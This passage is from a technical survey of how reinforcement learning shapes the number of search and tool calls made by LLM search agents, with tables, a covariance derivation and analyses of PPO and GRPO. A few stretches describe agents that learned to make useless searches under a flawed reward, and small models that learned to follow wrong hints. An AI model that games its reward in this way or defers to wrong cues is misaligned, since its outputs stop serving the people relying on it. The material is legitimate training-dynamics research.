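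In *DeepDive*, Lu, Hou and colleagues (2025) measured how much searching each training stage added, also starting from QwQ-32B. They first used supervised training on 858 successful episodes in which Claude 4 Sonnet answered questions built from chains of facts in a knowledge graph, with names and dates made deliberately vague. They then used GRPO on 2,234 more questions of the same kind. The table gives the average number of tool calls per question on four benchmarks, the first a random sample of 266 BrowseComp questions. It also includes versions they trained on HotpotQA for comparison.

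| Training so far | BrowseComp sample | BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | xbench-DeepSearch | SEAL-0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (QwQ-32B with tools) | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Supervised, HotpotQA | 20.2 | 11.1 | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Supervised, DeepDive questions | 32.7 | 24.1 | 15.4 | 13.0 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on HotpotQA | 33.2 | 23.3 | 15.1 | 13.6 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on DeepDive questions | 36.3 | 24.9 | 16.7 | 14.5 |

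On the BrowseComp sample, the count rose by 34.8 calls in total, and the supervised stage added 31.2 of them, or about 90%. Reinforcement learning on DeepDive's own questions raised the count by 3% to 12%, depending on the benchmark, while reinforcement learning on HotpotQA questions hardly changed it.

Lu and colleagues also plot tool calls on the BrowseComp sample during reinforcement learning and report a rise. The rise can't come from a change in the test questions, which stay fixed, but it is much smaller than the increase from imitation.

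DeepDive's reward probably held the count down. It gives 1 for a correct answer in an episode with no formatting errors and 0 otherwise, minus 0.1 times the average similarity between the agent's queries. The similarity of two queries is the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words in both. "Solar fridge developer" and "solar fridge inventor" share two of four distinct words, so their similarity is 0.5. An agent can send more queries without a larger penalty if they differ enough.

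Lu and colleagues trained a version without this penalty and found that the penalty reduced tool calls by roughly 14%. If that reduction also applies to the final average of 36.3, the agent would have reached about 42 calls without the penalty. Reinforcement learning would then have added more than nine calls instead of 3.6, still far fewer than the supervised stage added.

### Flat and rising curves after a supervised stage

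Li and colleagues tested the supervised stage more directly in WebSailor. They trained a 32B Qwen2.5 model once with reinforcement learning alone and once with a supervised stage first. That stage used just over 2,000 episodes, each with a correct answer, more than five tool calls and no more than 32,000 tokens. For both versions, the reward depended mostly on the answer, with a tenth of it for correct format. Episodes were limited to 30 tool calls, which is short by ASearcher's standards.

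When reinforcement learning followed a supervised stage, the number of calls started high and stayed stable throughout. Without the supervised stage, it rose steadily but remained much lower. Li and colleagues do not give the call counts in their text. The version without the supervised stage gained more accuracy during reinforcement learning, but its final accuracy was still well below that of the other version.

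The agent whose call count rose steadily made fewer searches than the agent whose count stayed flat. Early papers had presented such a rise as a sign of learning to search. The agent with the flat count had already learned by imitation to make many calls, though reinforcement learning may still have changed which calls it made.

It's unclear why the high curve stayed flat. The agent may already have been making about as many calls as the reward justified, or 50 steps may have been too few for further growth. The limit of 30 calls could also have contributed, since Li and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 needed up to 40 for some of their generated questions.

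The count can keep growing after a supervised stage, though. In *WebExplorer*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with a supervised stage and then GRPO, allowing up to 100 turns and a context (the text the model can read at once) of 128,000 tokens. During reinforcement learning, the average number of tool calls rose by around 45%, from about 11 to more than 16, and the average episode grew to more than 40,000 tokens. This is the clearest rise in average tool calls among the long-limit runs, but the final average was still only about a sixth of the turn limit.

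WebExplorer's training questions were designed to need long searches. A language model explored the web from a starting topic and wrote a question about what it found. It then rewrote the question five times to remove clues, for example by replacing "Manchester United" with "First Division giant". These rewrites raised Claude 4 Sonnet's turn count from 7.9 to 9.9 and lowered its accuracy from 86.6% to 67.1%.

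DeepDive's average call count grew by less than WebExplorer's, but it started much higher. A model that already makes 33 calls may have less to gain from making more. The studies also differ in model size, reward, training questions and context limit, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

The trained agent in *MiroThinker* (2025), from MiroMind, has the highest limit, at 600 tool calls in a context of 256,000 tokens. It comes in 8B, 30B and 72B versions based on Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Its training has three stages: imitation of successful episodes, preference optimisation (learning from comparisons between better and worse episodes), and reinforcement learning.

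The MiroMind team attributes this capacity for long episodes to reinforcement learning. It compares the agent's call counts only before and after that stage, so the evidence can't show whether the number rose steadily, jumped early or peaked before the end. The 600 calls are a ceiling and give little indication of the average. They also include calls to run code and move files, since MiroThinker has tools for those as well as for searching and reading pages.

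### Searches and page visits

All these agents can open web pages, but among the studies with high turn limits, only ASearcher plots searches and page visits separately, and it does so for its smaller models.

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B to use a stored copy of Wikipedia, with no supervised stage and a limit of 32 turns. In both runs, the agent wrote more tokens and made more tool calls as training went on. Searches rose to as many as six per episode, more than in Search-R1 or R1-Searcher. They don't specify whether six is an average, but it probably is, since they compare it with averages from the earlier papers. Either way, six is far below the 32-turn limit, so something else must have stopped the growth.

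The 7B model never learned to visit pages properly, and the 14B model did so only late in training, after it had learned to search more. A single tool-call curve for this run would not have shown that the early growth came almost entirely from searching.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the 7B model was too small to learn to summarise long pages without a supervised stage. ASearcher has no separate summariser, so the agent has to condense each page itself before continuing. If its summaries are poor, episodes with page visits won't score any better than episodes without them, so an outcome reward won't reinforce the visits. This mechanism seems right to me, but testing it would require a run with a separate summariser.

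WebSailor's agent avoids this difficulty because a 72B model reads each page for it and returns only what is relevant to a stated goal. Li and colleagues print one complete episode, in which the agent looks for details about a software developer who built a solar-powered fridge. It makes six searches, which contain at least 15 queries between them, and three page visits. Its search count is therefore six, nine or at least 15, depending on whether we count search calls, all tool calls or individual queries.

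In DeepDive, too, most of the calls are searches, although Lu and colleagues don't give separate totals for searches and page visits. During reinforcement learning, the agent changed how it worded its queries as well as how often it searched. They report that the share of queries with an exact phrase in quotation marks rose from about 30% to 40% early in training and then fell below 25%. The share that used a minus sign to exclude a word rose from 14% to 18%.

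The evidence on browsing depth is thin. Page visits increased under an outcome reward in the 14B ASearcher run, but none of these studies establishes that agents open more pages per search as training proceeds. DeepResearcher's turn counts aren't enough to determine this either.

### How the context limits growth

A turn limit of 100 has no effect if the agent runs out of context first. Suppose that the context holds L tokens, the prompt takes up q, and each turn adds w tokens of the model's own writing and r tokens of tool results. If everything stays in the context, the number of turns N can't exceed

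N = (L − q) / (w + r)

WebExplorer's final averages were about 40,000 tokens and 16 calls per episode, or roughly 2,500 tokens per call. At that rate, an episode would fill the 128,000-token context after about 51 calls, around half the turn limit. DeepDive had a tighter limit of 51,200 tokens during reinforcement learning, so an episode with 36 calls would fit only if the calls, including the reasoning before each one, averaged no more than about 1,400 tokens.

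Tool design strongly affects how many turns fit in the context. *Lost in the Maze* describes how agents that scrape every search result quickly fill their context with long, noisy pages. If one call returns ten pages of 3,000 tokens each, four calls take up 120,000 tokens. Summarising each page, as WebSailor, MiroThinker and ASearcher do, means each call adds far fewer tokens, which leaves room for more turns.

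MiroThinker also removes old tool results. It keeps all of the agent's reasoning and actions, but only the K most recent results, so the limit becomes

N = (L − q − K·r) / w

If an agent has a 256,000-token context and a 500-token prompt, writes 300 tokens per turn and receives 3,000 tokens per result, it can run for about 77 turns when it keeps every result and about 800 when it keeps only the last five. Without trimming, 600 calls would fit only if each call and its result averaged 427 tokens or less. The MiroMind team reports that removing old results didn't reduce performance.

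ASearcher's QwQ agent trims even more. It discards the model's full reasoning, keeps short summaries of it along with the tool calls, and shows the model only the last 25,000 characters of this history. The input never exceeds about 10,000 tokens, however long the episode gets, so only the turn limit caps the episode's length. This is how one episode could produce 400,000 tokens. Early searches eventually drop out of view, however, so the agent may repeat some of them in very long episodes.

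Context limits can also reduce the number of calls through the reward. In DeepDive, an episode that runs out of context before answering earns nothing for correctness, just like a wrong answer. If other attempts at the question succeed, training makes these long episodes less likely, even if a few more calls would have led to the answer. Li and colleagues found that many of WebSailor's failures came from exceeding the context limit.

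Agents from October 2026 still work within limits like these. *LexiHorizon* (2026) limits both the number of turns and the context length for an agent whose search tool can return quite different results for similar queries. *FALCA* (2026) describes an agent that compresses its context as it goes and has a time limit for each episode. Under a time limit, slow web pages can end an episode after only a few calls.

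### Comparing the long-limit runs

The height of these curves depends partly on the questions. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 6.5 turns on ASearcher's training questions, 8.2 on WebSailor's and 9.9 on WebExplorer's. The starting count also depends on how researchers prompt the model. QwQ-32B made only 1.5 calls per question on DeepDive's BrowseComp sample, but many calls on the GAIA question with Search-o1's prompting.

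The table includes the shorter-limit ASearcher and WebSailor runs for comparison. Calls are averages unless the table states otherwise.

| Run | Starting model | Supervised stage | Limits | Calls at the start of reinforcement learning | Calls at the end | Length | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASearcher, Gao and colleagues | QwQ-32B | No | 128 turns; input of about 10,000 tokens | Not stated | Longest episodes exceed 100 | Longest episodes exceed 400,000 output tokens | Rises |
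| ASearcher 7B, Gao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | No | 32 turns | Not stated | Up to 6 searches; no valid page visits learned | Rises | Searches rise |
| ASearcher 14B, Gao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | No | 32 turns | Not stated | Up to 6 searches, plus page visits | Rises | Searches rise; page visits appear late |
| WebSailor, Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | Yes | 30 calls; supervised episodes up to 32,000 tokens | High, no figure | High, no figure | Not stated | Flat |
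| WebSailor without supervised stage, Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | No | 30 calls | Low, no figure | Still much lower, no figure | Not stated | Rises steadily |
| DeepDive, Lu and colleagues | QwQ-32B | Yes | 51,200 tokens in training; 75 turns in tests during training | 32.7 | 36.3 | Not stated | Rises |
| WebExplorer, Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Yes | 100 turns; 128,000 tokens | About 11 | More than 16 | Grows to more than 40,000 tokens | Rises |
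| *MiroThinker* | Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 | Yes, then preference optimisation | 600 calls; 256,000 tokens | No average stated | No average stated | Not stated | Before-and-after comparison only |

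## Does the count rise because searching improves the answer?

The count rises partly because searching improves the answer. Under an outcome reward, it tends to rise when attempts with more searches score higher than other attempts at the same question. When researchers replaced the search results with random passages, agents soon stopped searching. But some agents searched more and more even when the search engine returned nothing, so a rising count doesn't prove that the extra searches help.

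### The covariance rule

Each training update makes some episodes more likely and others less likely. Take one question, and suppose the update multiplies the probability of every possible episode by exp(η × A), then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Here η is a small step size and A is the advantage, the episode's reward r minus the average reward for that question. If s is the episode's search count and E[...] is an average over episodes from the model before the update, the new average search count is

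E[s × exp(ηA)] / E[exp(ηA)]

When η is small, exp(ηA) is close to 1 + ηA. The average advantage is zero, so the denominator is close to 1 and the numerator is close to E[s] + η × E[s × A]. Subtracting the old average, E[s], leaves

change in average search count ≈ η × E[s × A] = η × Cov(s, r)

So the search count changes at a rate equal to the covariance of search count and reward. The covariance is positive if episodes with more searches tend to earn more reward.

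The choice of baseline doesn't matter here. Subtracting a different constant from every reward for the question changes all the weights by the same factor, and the rescaling cancels that factor. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which affects how fast the change happens but not its direction.

Suppose the model attempts a question eight times, searching once in four attempts and three times in the other four, for an average of two searches. Each correct answer earns a reward of 1. If four attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.5, and whether training raises or lowers the search count depends on which four are correct.

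| Correct with one search | Correct with three searches | Average of s × r | Average s × average r | Covariance | Search count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1.25 | 1.00 | +0.25 | Rises |
| 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.75 | 1.00 | −0.25 | Falls |
| 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | No push |

With a step size of 0.1, an update in the first case raises the average from 2 to about 2.025.

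When there are only two kinds of episode, the covariance simplifies to

p × (1 − p) × (difference in searches) × (difference in accuracy)

where p is the share of episodes with more searches. In the first case, this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.25. If 95% of episodes already made three searches, with the same gap in accuracy, it would be only 0.0475. A search count can therefore level off while searching is as useful as ever, simply because few episodes with fewer searches remain. And if every attempt makes exactly one search, the rule gives no push in either direction, however much a second search would help.

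The search count can change even when the covariance is zero. Suppose attempts with one search and attempts with three are both right half the time in the long run. In a group of eight, with four of each, the correct answers would divide evenly between the two kinds only about 27% of the time. In the other 73% of groups, chance pushes the count up or down. These pushes mostly cancel over a large batch, but the count can still drift, and even a small bias elsewhere in the training method can set the direction.

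### How closely real training follows the rule

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives an exact version of the rule for any measurable trait s of a model's output. If ω is an episode's probability after an update divided by its probability before, the average of s changes by exactly Cov(ω, s). Replacing ω with 1 + ηA gives the approximate rule above. The exact version is a case of the Price equation, which George Price introduced in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait in a population.

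The full equation has a second term for traits whose value in a given episode can change as the model changes, such as patterns in the model's internal activity. That term is zero for search counts because an episode with three searches still has three after the update.

Soubki and colleagues tested the rule on small language models, not search agents. In one experiment, they trained a 0.5B Qwen2.5 model on multiple-choice arithmetic with GRPO-style updates. Each prompt included a hint from another person, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They varied how often the hints were right during training, then measured how much the model followed wrong hints.

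When the training hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, the wrong hints had almost no influence by the end. When they were right 75% or 90% of the time, two of three runs at each level ended up following nearly every wrong hint, as did one of three at 50%. This is consistent with the covariance rule, because with four options, a hint that is right a quarter of the time is no better than a guess, so following it earns no extra reward. The covariance estimates, added up over training, came within 0.016 of the measured change on average.

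These estimates can only be made after an update, because calculating ω requires the model from both before and after it. In another experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of a 2B model. The sign of a feature's initial correlation with reward usually matched the direction in which the feature later moved. The size of the change varied, and most features levelled off after three to five updates while accuracy was still improving. For a search agent, the initial covariance might similarly predict which way the count moves at first, but not its final level.

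Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related method, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

Real updates differ from simple exponential reweighting. The same weights produce the answers to every question, so learning to search twice on one question can raise the count on others where a second search doesn't help. Training samples only a few attempts per question, so it gives an imprecise estimate of the covariance. Clipping limits how far each update can move the model, and many runs also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, which pulls the count back towards its initial value. The rule still helps predict whether an outcome reward will push the count up or down, but it is unlikely to match the curve of a whole run closely.

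### When the covariance is misleading

The covariance can be positive even if the extra searches change no answers. In the Search-R1 perfume episode, the agent had already found the answer, McComb, Mississippi, before it made a third search to check it. Suppose an agent usually checks when it has found a convincing answer and doesn't when it is guessing. Episodes with a check will be right more often even if the check never corrects a mistake, so training will make checking more common.

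The covariance can also be negative when extra searches help. Suppose the first query finds the right passage in half of the attempts at a question. Those attempts stop there and are right 90% of the time. The others search again, which raises their accuracy from 10% to 40%. The covariance is still 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 × (0.4 − 0.9) = −0.125, so the rule predicts a falling count. The model can search less by writing the better first query more often, which makes the second search unnecessary.

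Higher scores in episodes with more searches don't establish that searching improves the answer. A more informative test is to change what the search engine returns, keep everything else the same, and train again.

### Four search engines

In their empirical study of search agents, Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B base with PPO on NQ and HotpotQA in four runs, each using a different method to choose the passages a search returned. The methods were random selection, BM25, an approximate version of E5, and exact E5. The approximate version compares a query with only some of the stored passages, which is faster but misses some good matches. Each search returned three passages of about 200 tokens from a stored copy of Wikipedia. Training lasted up to 600 steps and stopped early if the reward curve showed that it had collapsed.

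| Search engine | Average recall | Search count during training | Average exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 0.000 | Falls quickly as the agent learns to avoid searching | 0.241 |
| BM25 | 0.176 | Rises gradually | 0.352 |
| Approximate E5 | 0.261 | Settles at a moderate level | 0.379 |
| Exact E5 | 0.304 | Settles at a moderate level | 0.430 |

The search count of the agent trained with random passages fell because the agent had learned to answer from memory. Its output hadn't broken down, since it still got 49.4% of TriviaQA questions right.

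Jin and colleagues print answers that show how the trained agents differ. One question is which member of the Hells Angels stabbed and beat someone at a 1969 rock concert. The agent trained with random passages doesn't search, mistakes the concert for Woodstock, and answers "Manson". The BM25 agent searches three times. Its first search identifies the Altamont Free Concert, but the next two have nearly the same wording and return the same passage about the Rolling Stones, and the agent gives a wrong name. The E5 agent searches once, finds an article on the death of Meredith Hunter, and correctly answers Alan Passaro.

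On a question about the film *Delicatessen*, the BM25 agent again searches three times and ends with "Fail to answer". The E5 agent searches twice and answers Terry Gilliam. That name was already in the first result, so the second search probably added nothing.

The BM25 curve shows that a worse search engine led to more searching. Jin and colleagues explain that the agent needs several refined queries to make up for poor results. A simple calculation supports this. If each search has a fixed chance q of finding the passage the agent needs, independent of earlier searches, then the chance of having found it after n searches is 1 − (1 − q)^n.

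| Chance per search | After one search | After two | After three | Gain from the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.06 |

In both rows the second search adds 0.21, but the third adds more than twice as much with the weaker engine. An outcome reward would therefore push the count higher when results are mediocre than when they are good. If results are useless, another search gains nothing. The calculation overstates the value of repeated searches because it treats them as independent, which in practice they aren't, as the two nearly identical queries about Altamont show.

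These results are good evidence that the content of the search results affects the count, because only the search engine changed. The size of the effect is less clear, because Jin and colleagues describe the curves without giving starting or final values and report one run per engine. A higher search count is also a poor sign of a better agent, since the BM25 agent searched more than the E5 agents but answered fewer questions correctly.

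Experiments with different amounts of training data also hint that the search count depends on how much searching helps. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B base on random subsets of the questions. The model never learned to search meaningfully when trained on a single question, but it learned to search stably with 100 or 1,000. This is most likely because a model can memorise one answer, after which searching can't improve its reward.

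### Random results and empty results

Jin and colleagues suggest that the agent given random passages stopped searching because the passages didn't help it solve problems. But unhelpful passages alone would not steadily push the agent towards zero searches, because episodes with and without a search would score the same and the covariance would be zero. Random passages must also do some harm, probably by distracting the agent or suggesting wrong answers.

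Su separated these two possibilities in some of the training runs for *Search-R1, Re-examined*. In some of these runs, each search returned three random, unrelated documents, and in others it returned none. Neither result gives the agent evidence, but the random documents can also mislead it.

In the main part of the sweep, Su trained four models (Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, each in base and instruction-tuned versions) with PPO and with GRPO, on NQ or on HotpotQA, for 16 combinations. Other runs changed the turn limit (one or four), whether the prompt stated the search budget, whether the model wrote out its reasoning, or what the retriever returned. Su tested the agents on NQ, TriviaQA, PopQA, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, and chose the checkpoint with the best average score from each run.

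Testing every combination of options would have taken 384 runs, and Su trained only some of them. The results below for random documents and empty results come only from 3B models, the smaller ones in the sweep, and the random-document tests used only base models. Su also found that the algorithm and a stated budget affected the search count, that many runs eventually collapsed, and that some models searched no more on multi-hop questions than on single-hop ones.

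| Model and training questions | Algorithm | Search results | Searches per question during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base, three runs | Not the same in every run | Random | From about 1.1 to 0 within about 150 steps |
| 3B base, NQ | PPO | Empty | From about 1.1 to about 3.2 |
| 3B base, HotpotQA | PPO and GRPO | Empty | Flat at around 1.0 |
| 3B instruct, NQ | PPO | Empty | Rises to 4.5, then collapses to 0 |
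| 3B instruct, NQ | GRPO | Empty | Flat at around 1.0, then collapses to 0 |

The random-document runs, which used a smaller model, agree with Jin and colleagues' result. Together, the two results are strong evidence that an outcome reward can teach an agent to stop searching when searching makes its answers worse.

The empty-result runs show that the reward doesn't reliably teach an agent to avoid useless searches. The instruction-tuned PPO agent increased its search count for about 250 steps even though the search engine never returned anything, and stopped only when the run broke down. Su concludes that the agents respond to the effect of searching on the reward and haven't learned to judge whether the tool is useful. I think that is right for these models, but experiments with 3B models are weak evidence of how a much stronger model would respond to a broken search engine.

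It is harder to explain why the two PPO counts on NQ rose instead of staying flat. Su suggests that PPO's exploration led the model to try more searches. But exploration alone doesn't favour more searches over fewer, so something else must have made the counts rise rather than fall.

The covariance may not have been zero. After each empty result, the model writes more reasoning, which may help it recall the answer, so an extra search could then improve the reward a little. Episodes with more searches could also be better formatted, and so more likely to contain an answer that the program can read. Su's curves can't distinguish these explanations from drift. A fairly direct test would be to calculate the covariance of search count and reward within each question, using the episodes from the run.

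The flat GRPO counts aren't strong evidence that GRPO resists useless searching. An average of about 1.0 could mean that nearly every attempt made one search, which would leave GRPO almost no multi-search episodes to reinforce.

### Costs that the reward leaves out

Su points out that the reward in these runs doesn't include the cost of calling the search engine. The covariance rule shows why such a cost can't restrain searching. If each search costs c, and the reward becomes r − c × s, then

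Cov(s, r − c × s) = Cov(s, r) − c × Var(s)

where Var(s) is the variance of the search count. Without the cost in the reward, the second term is missing. The company running the agent may pay for every query, but the updates are the same whether a query costs nothing or a hundred dollars.

In the eight-attempt example, every count is one away from the average of 2, so the variance is 1. If attempts with one search and attempts with three were equally accurate, a penalty of 0.1 per search would change the covariance from 0 to −0.1, and the count would fall. If attempts with three searches were right more often, the penalty would lower the covariance from 0.25 to 0.15, and the count would still rise, but more slowly.

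In that second case, the count stops rising when the reward includes a penalty of 0.25 per search. This equals the accuracy gained per extra search, since two more searches raise accuracy from 25% to 75%. More generally, training pushes the count down once the penalty per search exceeds Cov(s, r) / Var(s), the slope of a straight line fitted to reward against search count. Soubki and colleagues suggest the same kind of penalty for restraining any unwanted trait that training amplifies, but they don't test it.

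Extra searches can lower the reward indirectly, as when an agent runs out of turns or context before it answers. Many reinforcement learning methods also discount later rewards, which could discourage long episodes, but Search-R1 does not. Under its exact-match reward, an answer earns the same reward after three searches as after one.

### Correct episodes with negative advantages

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *PyVision-RL*, offer another explanation for rising tool use. Their agent, PyVision-Image, answers questions about images by writing Python code, for example to crop or enlarge part of a picture. Its 7B vision-language model was first trained on about 7,000 successful examples with at least two turns of tool use. The agent's average number of tool calls then rose during 700 steps of reinforcement learning.

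The reward in this run directly favours tool use. A correct answer earns 1 plus 0.1 for each tool call, and a wrong answer earns nothing. Suppose all eight attempts at a question are correct, four with one call and four with three. Their rewards are 1.1 and 1.3, with an average of 1.2. Zhao and colleagues subtract the average but don't divide by the standard deviation, so the one-call attempts get an advantage of −0.1 and the three-call attempts get +0.1. Training therefore makes the one-call attempts less likely, even though they are correct.

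Zhao and colleagues found that the average number of tool calls rose as the share of correct episodes with a negative advantage fell. They hypothesise that calls rose mainly because correct episodes with fewer calls received negative advantages.

A negative correlation is weak support for this idea. The share measures how strong the proposed push is at a given moment, while the average number of calls is the accumulated result of all earlier pushes, so it would be better to compare the share with how fast the calls are rising. Also, two measures that both change steadily during training will be correlated even if neither affects the other.

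The bonus is a simpler explanation. In the earlier case, two of the four attempts with one call are correct, as are two of the four with three calls. The average reward is now 0.6, so every correct attempt has a positive advantage. Yet the covariance between tool calls and reward is +0.05, and the count still rises. The bonus increases tool use whether or not any correct attempt gets a negative advantage.

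An experiment by Zhao and colleagues also suggests that the bonus causes the rise. When they removed it, the average number of tool calls fell quickly and stayed low. Late in training, the run with the bonus was slightly more accurate on most of their benchmarks but slightly less accurate on two mathematics benchmarks. On V*, a test of finding small details in images, it scored 86.4% after 500 steps, against 84.4% without the bonus.

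They also tested sampling more training questions than needed and keeping those whose attempts varied most in reward, which greatly reduced the number of correct episodes with negative advantages. If the hypothesis is right, tool calls should rise more slowly with this method than without it. They compare accuracy with and without the method, but show effects on tool calls only for the bonus and the turn limit.

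This explanation can't account for the rise in Search-R1-style runs trained with GRPO and exact match. If every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong one earns 0, the group's average reward can't exceed 1, so a correct episode can't have a negative advantage. A correct episode could have one under F1, if its answer overlaps less with the reference than the other attempts' answers do, or under a reward with a formatting bonus. But even then, there would be no bonus for extra searches to push the count in a consistent direction.

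### Dividing by the length of an episode

The way the algorithm averages over tokens can also favour longer episodes. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that standard GRPO divides the loss for each episode by its number of tokens, so the push on each token depends on the episode's length. For example, if two wrong episodes both have an advantage of −0.8, but one has 200 tokens and the other 400, each token gets a push of −0.004 in the short episode and −0.002 in the long one. Training therefore discourages the long wrong episode less. Among correct episodes, it encourages the short ones more.

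Liu and colleagues proposed a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant instead of response length and no longer divides the advantage by the standard deviation. They compared it with GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B base on mathematics questions, without search. Response length rose along with reward in both runs, but it kept rising under GRPO after the improvement in reward slowed, while under Dr. GRPO it grew much less. On the test questions, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter. Dr. GRPO makes two changes at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length, but the results suggest that this bias can add to a rise in length without causing all of it.

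*RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports the idea that wrong answers cause the extra length. In its experiments with a simpler training method, a model trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct ones.

Other researchers expect the effect in GRPO to be small. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), the bias shortens responses when accuracy is high and lengthens them when accuracy is low. However, the contributions from correct and incorrect responses roughly balance in a GRPO step. The bias has a larger effect in GSPO, a variant that compares the probabilities of whole responses instead of single tokens.

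In the eight-attempt example, suppose each attempt with one search has 200 tokens and each attempt with three has 400. GRPO's advantages add up to zero over the group, so if the three-search attempts have a positive total, the one-search attempts have an equally large negative total. Dividing each total by a length changes its size but not its sign, so the count still rises if the three-search attempts are more accurate and falls if they are less accurate. If accuracy is the same, both totals are zero and the division has no effect.

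When attempts have more than two different lengths, the bias can determine whether the average search count rises or falls. Suppose that out of six attempts, two make one search, two make two and two make three, and only those with two searches are correct. The covariance of search count and reward is zero. But if the attempts have 200, 300 and 400 tokens respectively, dividing by length discourages each three-search attempt half as strongly as each one-search attempt. The average count then rises, although three searches work no better than one.

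The effect is much larger if the code counts retrieved passages in an episode's length, since they usually make up most of the tokens an extra search adds.

PPO as originally defined doesn't divide by length, but Liu and colleagues found this division in all five open-source PPO programs they checked, including verl, on which the Search-R1 code is based. The bias may matter more in PPO, because its advantages for one question don't have to add up to zero. If the critic predicts a reward of 0.3 and all eight attempts fail, they can all get an advantage of about −0.3, whereas GRPO would give them zero. Dividing by length then weakens the push against longer attempts, so they become relatively more common. A critic that predicts too low a reward would have the opposite effect.

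This could have contributed to the rising search counts in Su's empty-result PPO runs, where a 3B model answering from memory would often fail. The curves alone don't show whether it did. Repeating those runs with the loss divided by a constant would show whether the count still climbs.

Length bias is unlikely to be the main cause of the rise in search calls in ReSearch, which used GRPO. In its 32B runs, the model searched more during the first 20 steps while the text it wrote became shorter.

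## Which training choices decide how high the count goes and where it levels off?

The algorithm, the training questions and the starting model all clearly affect how often agents search. With the same questions and starting model, agents trained with PPO usually search more than agents trained with GRPO. Small base models often fail to get past one search. The questions probably matter most when the limit on searches is high. GRPO agents level off at one or two searches on the usual question sets, but can make ten or more on questions built for long searches. The effect of the reward is much less clear, because researchers who compare rewards rarely report how often each agent searched.

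### PPO, GRPO and Reinforce++

Su's sweep gives the most direct comparison of PPO and GRPO. With PPO, search counts generally climbed towards three, the number that the four-turn limit leaves room for, but the two 7B agents trained on NQ peaked at about four. With GRPO, the counts mostly levelled off between one and two.

Four searches are possible because a turn can contain several queries. An agent that sends one query in its first turn, two in its second and one in its third makes four searches and still has a turn left for the answer.

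Su describes the PPO search-call count for the 3B base model trained on HotpotQA as flat at around 1.0, which contradicts Su's statement elsewhere that the count rose substantially in every PPO run.

The gap between the algorithms is smaller at the checkpoints with the best test scores. The table gives the average number of searches per test question at those checkpoints, with equal weight for single-hop and multi-hop questions.

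| Starting model | Training questions | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base | NQ | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| 3B base | HotpotQA | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3B instruct | NQ | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 3B instruct | HotpotQA | 1.67 | 2.51 |
| 7B base | NQ | 1.72 | 2.19 |
| 7B base | HotpotQA | 1.67 | 1.80 |
| 7B instruct | NQ | 1.68 | 1.97 |
| 7B instruct | HotpotQA | 1.89 | 2.45 |

The PPO agent searched more in every pair except the two with the 3B base model, where both agents made about one search.

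Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, found a similar gap with Qwen2.5-7B. They kept Search-R1's questions, retriever and exact-match reward, used a prompt that doesn't ask for written-out reasoning, and varied only the algorithm between runs. The PPO agent averaged 1.97 searches and the GRPO agent 1.44. An agent trained with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that weights each episode by its reward without subtracting a baseline, averaged 1.35.

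The PPO agent's extra searches did not make it more accurate. Xu and colleagues report overall scores of 0.437 for REINFORCE, 0.433 for GRPO and 0.422 for PPO, but these averages aren't comparable. The PPO figure weights all seven test sets equally, while the other two average the single-hop mean with the multi-hop mean. With equal weights throughout, the three methods are nearly tied, at 0.425 for REINFORCE and 0.422 for both GRPO and PPO.

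It's unclear why PPO leads to more searching. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the critic, which has trouble predicting the reward over a long episode and so, in their view, fails to penalise redundant searches. But an inaccurate critic doesn't necessarily encourage searching. Suppose an agent has just found the passage it needs. It will be right 80% of the time whether it answers now or searches again, but the critic predicts only 50%. If the advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction, as in Search-R1, both choices get the same average advantage, +0.3.

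A poor critic makes the updates noisier and, combined with the length bias described earlier, could push the count up or down. The learning rate is another possible cause. In their empirical study, Jin and colleagues trained the 3B and 7B models with a learning rate twice as high for PPO as for GRPO. If a comparison copies those settings, the PPO agent may search more partly because it has moved further from its starting point. That would explain a slower climb under GRPO better than it would explain a plateau.

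*R-Search* also compares the two algorithms, using instruction-tuned 3B and 7B models. It reports that valid searches rose during training, but not which algorithm led to more of them.

In R1-Searcher, training with GRPO led to more searching than training with Reinforce++. Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each algorithm under a limit of eight searches. The GRPO agent also wrote longer responses, but the two agents earned similar rewards. In testing, the GRPO agent did better on Bamboogle, whose questions were not in the training data, and the Reinforce++ agent did better on HotpotQA.

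This result is compatible with Su's, because Su compared GRPO with PPO, while Song and colleagues compared GRPO with Reinforce++. Both results fit an order in which PPO agents search most, GRPO agents less and Reinforce++ agents least. The figures from Xu and colleagues look similar, with REINFORCE last. However, REINFORCE is a different algorithm from Reinforce++, and it trailed GRPO by less than 0.1 searches.

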